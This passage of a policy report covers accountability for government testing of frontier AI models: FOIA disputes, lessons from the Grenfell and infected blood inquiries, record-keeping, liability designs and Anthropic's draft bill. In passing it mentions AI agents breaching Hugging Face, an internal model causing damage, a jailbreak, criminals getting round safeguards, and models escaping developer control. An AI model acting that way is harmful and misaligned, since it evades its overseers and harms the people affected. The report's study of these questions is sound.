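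Politicians from both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the National Security Agency's role in testing but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings helped other researchers and had made businesses aware of security flaws in Chinese models. In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the ban and explain why CAISI had lost two leaders within months. Khanna (2026) also asked why CAISI had removed information about its testing agreements. According to Transformer, in May the Commerce Department took down a web page about its agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why.

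### The unpublished framework

The rules for testing are harder for the public to see than the results. On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the voluntary framework that the White House had just completed. It also asked which companies were taking part and what law authorised the framework. The law gives agencies ten days to decide whether to speed up an urgent request. On the tenth day, Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). Such delays are common. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* notes that the backlog of requests reached a record high in the 2025 fiscal year.

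Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September. The first release, from the White House science office, came to 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported. On 30 October the government said it was withholding all 30 of the other records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list that it gave the group:

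- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- The record about its legal authority is a draft executive order from 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final one.
- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early.

The government argued that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and would reveal confidential customer lists. The concern about customer lists has some force, since attackers could use a list of organisations with early access to a hacking model to choose targets. The national security argument is harder to accept for the framework, because the exemption covers only properly classified information. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official who acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified and added that this "doesn’t mean we are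 going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified some or all of it since then. The judge can read the document privately and decide whether the exemption applies, but no ruling is known.

Protect Democracy is a party to the dispute and its complaint contains allegations, not findings, but its main argument is sound. Congress cannot properly oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. Secrecy also favours the large developers that have read the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

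### CAISI and the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. On 8 November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

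Critics quoted in the story feared the White House might change or soften findings to please the AI industry. Others thought closer contact with the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. In June senior officials paid little attention to CAISI's evaluations of Fable and Mythos, and testers who work more closely with those officials have a better chance of being heard.

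The informality is the larger problem for accountability. If a White House adviser tells a tester over the phone to drop a warning, the Commerce Department's inspector general may find no trace of the instruction. Freedom of information law applies to both White House offices, but the government has already relied on an exemption that covers presidential communications. If there were a formal transfer with written instructions, Congress would at least know whom to question.

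### Grenfell

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. About 900 bereaved relatives, survivors and residents settled their civil claims in 2023, so no judge ruled on who was at fault. A public inquiry led by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired appeal judge, identified who was at fault in its final report on 4 September 2024 and concluded that all the deaths were avoidable.

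The inquiry blamed the Grenfell fire on decades of failure by central government and the construction industry. In 2001, a government-commissioned fire test showed that cladding panels with the kind of plastic core later used at Grenfell burned violently. The responsible department neither published the result nor tightened its rules. After a fire at another London tower block killed six people in 2009, a coroner urged the department to revise its fire safety guidance, but it had not finished doing so by 2017. The inquiry found that officials were well aware of the danger by 2016, and that the department was so intent on deregulation that it delayed or ignored even matters of life and death.

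Moore-Bick accused the manufacturers of "systematic dishonesty". Arconic, which made the cladding panels, had hidden test results showing how badly the panels burned when folded into the shape used on the tower. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, used fire-resistant boards to pass a test and did not mention them in its marketing. Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, relied for years on a 2005 test of a wall system, although it had changed the product in 2006 and later tests had gone badly. Arconic denies selling an unsafe product. Kingspan has admitted serious failings but says they did not cause the disaster.

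The private bodies that should have caught this were also at fault. The British Board of Agrément issued a misleading certificate for Arconic's panels, and the inquiry found that it had been too anxious to keep its customers. The inquiry also criticised the Building Research Establishment, the formerly state-owned laboratory that ran many of the tests, for poor science and for putting commercial interests ahead of rigour. An AI developer could do what Kingspan did and cite a government test of one version of a model while selling a later one.

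A negligence claim over the government's silence after 2001 would have faced the English rule on omissions. The inquiry did not have to decide whether officials owed the residents a duty of care, so it could ask what they knew and why they did nothing. It could also compare the conduct of the government, manufacturers and certifiers, a comparison that separate settlements would not have produced.

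But the inquiry could not punish anyone, because the Inquiries Act 2005 bars inquiries from ruling on civil or criminal liability. To persuade witnesses to speak freely, the Attorney General had promised in 2020 that prosecutors would not use their oral evidence against them. Police said in May 2024 that prosecutors would probably need until the end of 2026 to decide on charges.

### Infected blood

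During the 1970s and 1980s, the National Health Service gave more than 30,000 people blood or blood products contaminated with HIV or hepatitis viruses. About 3,000 of them have died as a result. Many had haemophilia, which prevents blood from clotting properly, and had received a treatment made from the pooled blood of thousands of donors, much of it imported from the United States.

On 9 May 1983 Spence Galbraith, who ran the national centre for monitoring infectious diseases, wrote to the health department recommending the withdrawal of blood products made from recent American donations until the risk of AIDS was clearer. That July an expert committee advising the medicines regulator decided against withdrawal, partly because it feared a shortage of treatment.

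Haemophilia patients with HIV sued the government, which settled in 1991 for £42 million without admitting liability and required them to give up any claim over hepatitis too. Some people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions won compensation in 2001 under product liability law, which did not require them to prove negligence. Neither case produced a full account of what the state had done.

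The Infected Blood Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Brian Langstaff, reported on 20 May 2024. He found that the authorities could largely have avoided the disaster and that the decision of July 1983 was wrong. Governments had repeatedly and falsely told the public that patients received the best treatment available, and civil servants had deliberately destroyed some relevant documents. Langstaff concluded that there had been a cover-up, driven more by a wish to save face and money than by an organised conspiracy.

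Because ministers and Parliament accepted these findings, they agreed to compensate victims without a court order. Parliament created a compensation authority within days of the report, and in October 2024 the government set aside £11.8 billion. Victims do not have to prove that a particular official was careless. But fewer than 500 people had received their full compensation by July 2025, when Langstaff published a further report criticising the delays.

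| | Grenfell Tower | Infected blood |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2001 fire test | Galbraith's letter, May 1983 |
| Harm | June 2017 | Mostly 1970 to 1991 |
| Government announced an inquiry | June 2017 | July 2017 |
| Final report | September 2024 | May 2024 |
| From warning to finding | About 23 years | 41 years |
| From harm to finding | 7 years | About 33 to 54 years |

If a model caused a disaster in December 2026, an inquiry that took as long as Grenfell's would report in early 2034. By then the developer might have deleted the model, and most of the testers would have changed jobs. A faster account is possible. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published their analysis of the Hugging Face breach about six weeks after the attack. They worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, according to the complaint by Protect Democracy. But they were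 studying one company's experiment with its cooperation, and an inquiry into several departments and developers would take longer.

### A duty of candour

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which the British government introduced in September 2025, would make it harder for officials to hide their mistakes from an inquiry. Campaigners call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster that killed 97 people and that the police falsely blamed on the fans.

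As introduced, the bill would require public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries and inquests. They would have to volunteer relevant information and correct earlier mistakes. An official who deliberately or recklessly broke this duty could go to prison for up to two years. Officials who seriously mislead the public would commit a separate offence.

The bill would cover AISI, because it applies to government departments and the people who work for them. It would also cover some contractors with public responsibilities. Under its duty of candour, a tester who knew that a colleague had skipped the hospital exercise would have to tell a coroner, even if the coroner did not ask about it. But the duty would not apply to everyday dealings with select committees or journalists, so it would not have sped up AISI's reply to Byrne.

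In January 2026 ministers postponed the bill's remaining stages in the Commons after a dispute over their proposal to let the head of each intelligence service control what its officers disclosed. Families bereaved by the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing objected because the inquiry into the attack had found that MI5 gave it an inaccurate account. The dispute matters for AI testing because the NCSC, which works closely with AISI, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Under a broad exception for the intelligence services, an inquiry could see AISI's side of a discussion about a dangerous model but not the NCSC's.

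### The minimum record

Candour is of little use without written records. For an outsider to judge a review years later, the state safety body needs to keep at least the following.

| Record | What a later forum could establish |
|---|---|
| The exact version tested, its safeguards and the access the developer gave | Whether the testers examined the model that did the harm |
| The test plan, with anything left out and the reason | Whether a tester chose to skip an exercise or forgot it |
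| Full transcripts and logs | Whether the results contained signs of the danger |
| Dated messages to the developer, ministers and other agencies | Who knew of the danger, and when |
| The conclusion, the reasons, any dissent and the names of those responsible | Who decided, and what they considered |
| Staff members' financial and career links to developers | Whether anyone had a conflict of interest |

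The body should write down its reasons when it makes a decision, because an explanation written after a disaster tends to make the decision look more considered than it was. A tester who receives an informal instruction, such as one given by phone, should also record it in a dated note.

An independent team could not repeat the test from written records alone. It would also need the test software and a preserved copy of the model, which the developer usually holds. The testing agreement should therefore require the developer to keep that copy and let an inquiry use it, even after withdrawing the model from sale.

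These records would contain working attack methods, so a thief could do serious harm with them. The body can reduce the risk by storing the methods separately under tighter security and by letting a judge or a cleared committee inspect them in private. It should still publish a short entry for each review, giving the version tested, the date, the dangers it tested for and the broad result. It could delay the entry until the developer has released the model or fixed a flaw.

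A second copy should go to an archive that the testers and their ministers do not control, because embarrassing files can be lost or destroyed, as the infected blood case shows. Illinois requires audit reports to be kept for five years, which would be too short for a government's own reviews. Twenty years would be safer, but even that would not have kept Galbraith's letter long enough for Langstaff's inquiry.

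## How should responsibility be divided?

The developer should pay for most of the harm its model does, because it designs the model, profits from it and usually decides whether to release it. The state should pay when its testers break binding rules or do harm themselves. Insurance or a common fund should cover what the developer cannot afford. But a bad division of these costs could lead officials to block useful models or let dangerous ones through in later reviews.

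### When should officials block a model?

Let H be the harm that a dangerous model would do if it went on sale, and B the benefit the public would lose if officials blocked a safe one. If the chance that the model is dangerous is p, the average harm from releasing it is p × H, and the average benefit lost by blocking it is (1 − p) × B. Officials should block the model when the average harm is greater than the average lost benefit, which is when p is greater than B ÷ (B + H).

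If H is $1 billion and B is $100 million, the threshold is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9 per cent. Officials should therefore block some models that are probably safe. But they may use a different threshold if one kind of mistake would hurt them more than the other.

| Officials' position | Share of H they bear | Share of B they bear | They block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| They feel both losses in full | 100% | 100% | 9% |
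| They fear a disaster much more than a delay | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| They are close to the industry | 5% | 50% | 50% |

Both distortions are expensive. Releasing a model with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous would cost $50 million on average and blocking it would cost $95 million, but the fearful officials would block it. If the chance were 40 per cent, releasing the model would cost $400 million on average and blocking it $60 million, but officials close to the industry would approve it.

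The threshold depends on the ratio of the two shares, not on their size. Officials who bore a tenth of each loss would also block at 9 per cent. Liability for missed dangers would therefore improve the decisions of officials who are too close to the industry, but worsen those of fearful officials.

Officials can also delay a model while they test it further. If a 90-day delay cost a quarter of the benefit, $25 million, and the extra tests were certain to reveal any danger, the delay would be worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeded about 2.4 per cent. Officials therefore need much weaker evidence to justify a short delay than a ban.

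H should include only the harm that blocking would prevent. If criminals could still do half the damage with another model, H falls to $500 million and the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. Anthropic made a similar argument about the Fable 5 jailbreak.

### Does blame make officials careful or timid?

Critics of drug regulation have long argued that it makes officials timid, because people can name the patients an approved drug has killed but not those who died waiting for a delayed one. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), an opinion piece by Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, applies this argument to AI. It quotes two scholars who wrote in 2007 that a fearful regulator demands unnecessary tests to give himself "cover should anything go wrong".

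Marchand points out that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although the number of drugs in testing had grown from around 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000. These figures are weak evidence that the FDA is timid, because approvals would also stay flat under an unchanged standard if the extra drugs were less promising or still in early trials.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat tested the charge more directly in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by comparing the harm from approving an ineffective drug with the harm from rejecting an effective one. The usual standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial. They calculated that the best figure was between 24 and 28 per cent for pancreatic cancer, a deadly disease with few treatments, and below 2 per cent for prostate cancer. By these estimates,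 the FDA was much too cautious about pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient about prostate cancer, so fear alone does not explain its standard.

Pressure for speed can make officials less careful. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues found that FDA approvals bunched just before legal deadlines, and that drugs approved at those times later had more safety problems. AI reviews could carry a similar risk, because testers may have 30 days or less.

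The best evidence from banking comes from American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, and that state leniency was associated with more bank failures. State supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, which made them somewhat like the officials in the table's last row. The study found no sign that they were lenient in order to get jobs at banks.

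These studies show that officials respond to pressure, which can push them towards caution or leniency. None of the studies compared officials who could be sued with officials who could not, so they do not show what the threat of lawsuits would add. In the United States the effect might be small, since the Treasury, not the agency at fault, pays most awards under the Federal Tort Claims Act, and a CAISI manager has more reason to fear angering the president than losing in court.

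In 2026 political pressure pushed both for and against stricter AI reviews. On 21 May, after calls from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, President Trump postponed signing an earlier draft of his executive order because it "could have been a blocker" (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). That draft was voluntary too, but it would have given the government 90 days of access before a launch. Three weeks later his administration took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. When political pressure changes this quickly, it would be hard to choose a level of liability that corrects for it.

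### How far does drug-style approval fit AI?

The 9 per cent threshold is useful only if officials can estimate the chance of danger. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask in *An FDA for AI?* whether officials could do this for AI as drug regulators do for drugs. The paper defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

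Such a system can improve a company's behaviour even if officials rarely refuse a product. A drug company makes more money from its newest drugs, so it tests more than it otherwise would to keep the regulator's goodwill for its next application. Leading AI developers release new models often, so they would have a similar reason to behave well.

Other conditions are harder to meet. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a customer can change a model's behaviour by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Officials would have to decide which changes create a new model that needs its own approval.

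Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. They can look for liver damage, for example, and count how often it occurs among thousands of patients. But Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign reliable probabilities to catastrophes that have never happened. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors' stress tests of financial institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

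A system that begins at release would miss two dangers. A thief can steal an unreleased model, and the model can also do damage while its developer is still using it internally, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Drugs differ in this respect, because an abandoned drug is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Enforcement takes people and money. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year.

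Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible, and testing has improved since they wrote. Tests on AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, clearly showed GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability, though not how well its safeguards worked. Approval would work best if the law required officials to answer narrow questions, such as whether a model can take over a defended network and whether its safeguards withstand a fixed set of attacks. A judge could also check afterwards whether officials had answered those questions competently, but would find it much harder to say whether the chance of a catastrophe had been 5 or 15 per cent.

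### Five ways to divide the cost

| Arrangement | Who compensates victims | Effect on officials | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer is liable | Developer | Politics sets their threshold | The developer may be unable to pay |
| Nuclear model | One company's insurance, then an industry pool | Little | A cap may leave victims short |
| State liable for breaking its own rules | State, alongside the developer | They follow the rules but remain free to judge | The rules may be vague |
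| No-fault fund | Fund, through a levy | Little | Careless companies may pay no more than careful ones |
| Shares by fault | Everyone at fault | Depends on who covers unpaid shares | Slow, and someone may be insolvent |

**Making the developer liable and the reviewer immune** is close to the present American position. It puts the cost on the company with the most control over the model. It works badly if that company is insolvent or if legislators have also given it a safe harbour, because the victims then have nobody to sue.

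**The nuclear model.** The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. Operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each power station. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The cover extends to suppliers and contractors, so victims do not have to work out which company was at fault. After the most serious accidents, operators also give up most of their legal defences, and victims need not prove negligence.

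Liability ends when this money runs out. Congress has promised to take whatever further action it considers necessary, but it has not committed to a sum. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note that the cap helps victims get money quickly but does not limit the harm an accident can do. They think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept certification.

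They also point out that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm done by outsiders if its security was inadequate. In the hospital attack, a similar rule would stop the AI developer from blaming everything on the criminal who got round its safeguards.

Under the nuclear model, an operator has little chance of passing the cost to its regulator. The owner of Three Mile Island, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, sued the government because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not warned it about an earlier incident at a similar plant. In 1984 a federal appeals court dismissed the claim under the discretionary function exception.

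Congress could build on *Berkovitz* by writing a short list of compulsory steps and making the government liable if officials skip one. The list might require testers to examine the version of the model that customers will use, run specified exercises and report serious results to a named official within a day. Congress should write the list itself because testers have a reason to keep their own rules vague.

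This arrangement would have little effect on how risky a model must seem before officials block it, because officials who followed the steps could block a model or let it through without fear of being sued over their judgement. The steps should also protect developers, for instance by requiring officials to show them the evidence and decide by a fixed date.

Legislators would still have to deal with causation. If a skipped exercise had only a 34 per cent chance of saving the patient, as in the hospital example, the law could award her family 34 per cent of their loss. Officials would then be unable to escape liability merely because a test often fails to prevent harm.

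Congress created a no-fault compensation programme for vaccine injuries in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease it prevents, pays for the programme. Claimants apply to a special court and do not have to prove that anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each should appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. The law limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000. Claimants must try the programme before suing a manufacturer, but they can reject its decision and then sue.

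A similar fund could spare the hospital family years of litigation over what AISI or the developer should have known. But deciding who qualifies would be difficult. A patient knows which vaccine she received, whereas the police may never learn which AI model a criminal used, or whether he used one. If the fund paid claims without proof that AI was involved, AI companies would be compensating victims of hacking in general.

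A flat levy also gives developers no reason to be careful. The fund could solve this by paying victims first and then suing any developer or contractor that was negligent. It would have more money and expertise for a long case than a bereaved family would.

### A $10 billion loss

The remaining arrangement, dividing liability by fault, seems the fairest until somebody cannot pay. Suppose an AI model causes $10 billion of damage, and a court finds the developer 70 per cent at fault, a contractor that tested the model 20 per cent and the state 10 per cent. The developer can pay only $6 billion of its $7 billion share, and the contractor only $0.1 billion of its $2 billion share.

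| | Share of the loss | Pays if liable only for its share | Pays if each is liable for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $7bn | $6bn | $6bn |
| Contractor | $2bn | $0.1bn | $0.1bn |
| State | $1bn | $1bn | $3.9bn |
| **Victims receive** | | **$7.1bn** | **$10bn** |

If each party pays only its own share, the victims lose $2.9 billion although they did nothing wrong. If each party is liable for the whole amount (joint and several liability), the state pays almost four times its share. If the state is immune, the victims receive $6.1 billion under either rule.

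In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate for the research group LawAI, Arnold (2023) recommended joint and several liability for harm involving AI. Victims seldom know which of the many companies involved caused their injury. This rule lets them sue any of the responsible companies, which then divide the damages among themselves. Arnold also proposed strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure, and limits on contracts that shift liability from powerful developers to smaller businesses.

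These arguments are strong when the defendants are companies but weaker when one is a state safety body. Victims and their lawyers would then have a reason to look for some small fault by the state, the only defendant that cannot run out of money. Officials might also become too cautious. If they bore 10 per cent of both H and B, they would block at a 9 per cent risk. If they bore 39 per cent of H, as the state does here, but only 10 per cent of B, they would block at 2.5 per cent. The effect would be smaller if the state were liable only for negligence, since careful officials could expect to pay nothing.

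Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap. If it enabled the developer to pay its full $7 billion share and the contractor to pay $1 billion of its $2 billion share, the gap would shrink from $2.9 billion to $1 billion. A small contractor probably could not get cover for its full share.

The best solution combines parts of several arrangements. The developer and contractor would be jointly liable and carry insurance. The state would pay only its own share, and only if it had failed to carry out a compulsory step or had directly caused harm. A fund financed by all the large developers would cover the rest, which in this example is $2.9 billion, or $580 million from each of five developers. The fund would pay whether or not the state was at fault, so victims would not need to blame the testers to receive full compensation.

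Developers would object to paying for a competitor's mistake, as nuclear operators might. But they would also have a reason to report a careless competitor, and they often know more about its methods than officials do.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic published a proposal for a testing system on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the system was modelled on aviation and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Quartz (2026) reported that fines would be linked to a developer's worldwide revenue and would rise with repeated violations.

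The draft bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, gave the government much less power. To suspend a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

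According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the court would not have to consider the harm of not blocking it.

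The draft partly addresses that complaint, because Commerce would already have had to prove an imminent catastrophe. But this requirement creates a different problem, because a judge might take "imminent" to mean more likely than not. The threshold would then be at least 50 per cent, the same as for the officials in the table who were too close to the industry.

| Possible mistake | Who would answer for it |
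|---|---|
| Commerce does not ask the court to block a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary, before Congress. A lawsuit against the government would probably fail |
| Commerce asks, but the judge refuses | Nobody in government would owe compensation, because judges are immune. An appeal court could reverse the decision |
| The judge blocks a safe model | The developer and its customers would bear the loss |

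A company that asks an American court for a temporary order usually has to put up money in case the order proves wrong. The federal government is exempt from this requirement, so Anthropic could win its case and still recover nothing for lost sales.

In the first two cases, victims could still sue the developer. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft preserved liability under state common law and that its risk thresholds did not absolve companies (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He argued that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, and that a court could act quickly in an emergency, as courts do over dangerous workplaces. He also said the bill would leave export controls in place. This claim is hard to reconcile with the bill's ban on suspensions by other agencies,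 unless a licence requirement like the one for Fable 5 does not count as a suspension.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, replied that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He added that courts can already order an employer to remove an imminent danger before hearing its side. Those orders last at most five days. The calculation for a 90-day delay supports him on short pauses, which are worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely, but it also supports Anthropic on long ones, because officials who can pause a model indefinitely no longer have to prove their case. The law could let officials pause a model for a week or two on their own authority and require a court's permission for anything longer.

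The bill's evaluators would have the best view of a developer's models, but they could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Commerce could then defend a failure to act by saying that no evaluator had warned it. Cimino has promised to revise the parts of the bill that override state laws, and has suggested that Anthropic is open to changing the thresholds.

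### Amodei's November plan

The following month, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a broader scheme in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It is based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and government involvement in the pace of development. Amodei rejects a general pause because he considers it infeasible and thinks it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

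Two of the five principles would affect who answers for a mistake, though none is a rule about compensation. Embedded evaluators would have access like that of employees, so they might have seen the agents' message board at OpenAI weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They could hardly say afterwards that the company hid the danger. If the evaluators worked for a private organisation, the law would have to specify when they must warn the government and whether the company could sue them for doing so. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

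The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already has a 14-day version, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. With a fixed wait, officials don't have to decide whether each model is dangerous, and it is harder for them to favour one company. Legislators would answer for its length. But evaluators would still have to find any dangers during the wait, and if they missed something, their work would face the same questions as a failed review.

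The plan would also let the government block risky training, which could cover internal models like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Officials would find B even harder to estimate for these models, because nobody outside the company would have used them.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Some members of Congress want to go further than the company's draft bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, so officials could no longer describe the timing of a release as the company's decision, as they did with GPT-5.6. The others are the draft SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER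 Act. None of the three overrides stronger state laws, so Illinois's audits could go ahead.

### The case against approval

Even some opponents of approval think a formal system would be better than the present one. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that the industry could capture a licensing agency, and that the agency could punish companies the president dislikes. But he thinks the administration's treatment of Fable 5 was in some ways worse, a "licensing system in disguise" without a public standard, published reasons or a proper appeal. Officials in a system created by Congress would at least have to explain their decisions.

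Görgen, a Brazilian government policy specialist, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the FDA with the intelligence agencies that now test AI models. The FDA consults the public on its rules, publishes its evaluations and can be challenged in court. The intelligence agencies keep their work secret by default and answer mainly to congressional committees. He also points out that people in São Paulo or Lagos use the same models but have no say in how the US government tests them.

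The risk of political favouritism is a good reason to require published standards and to let courts review decisions to block a model. It is a weaker reason to deny officials any power, since the administration restricted Fable 5 without an approval system. Congress may still choose a modest law. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026), published after the midterm elections, argues that the prospect of a presidential veto should push the new Congress towards light regulation.

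Appeals would also give officials who want to avoid court a reason to clear models. If officials block a model, its developer knows that it has lost money and can afford a lawyer. If they clear a dangerous one, nobody appeals, because the people it will hurt do not yet know that it will hurt them. Congress could reduce this pressure by requiring officials to publish their reasons for clearing a model as well as for blocking one, and by letting a tester who disagrees with a clearance take the case to an independent panel before the model goes on sale.
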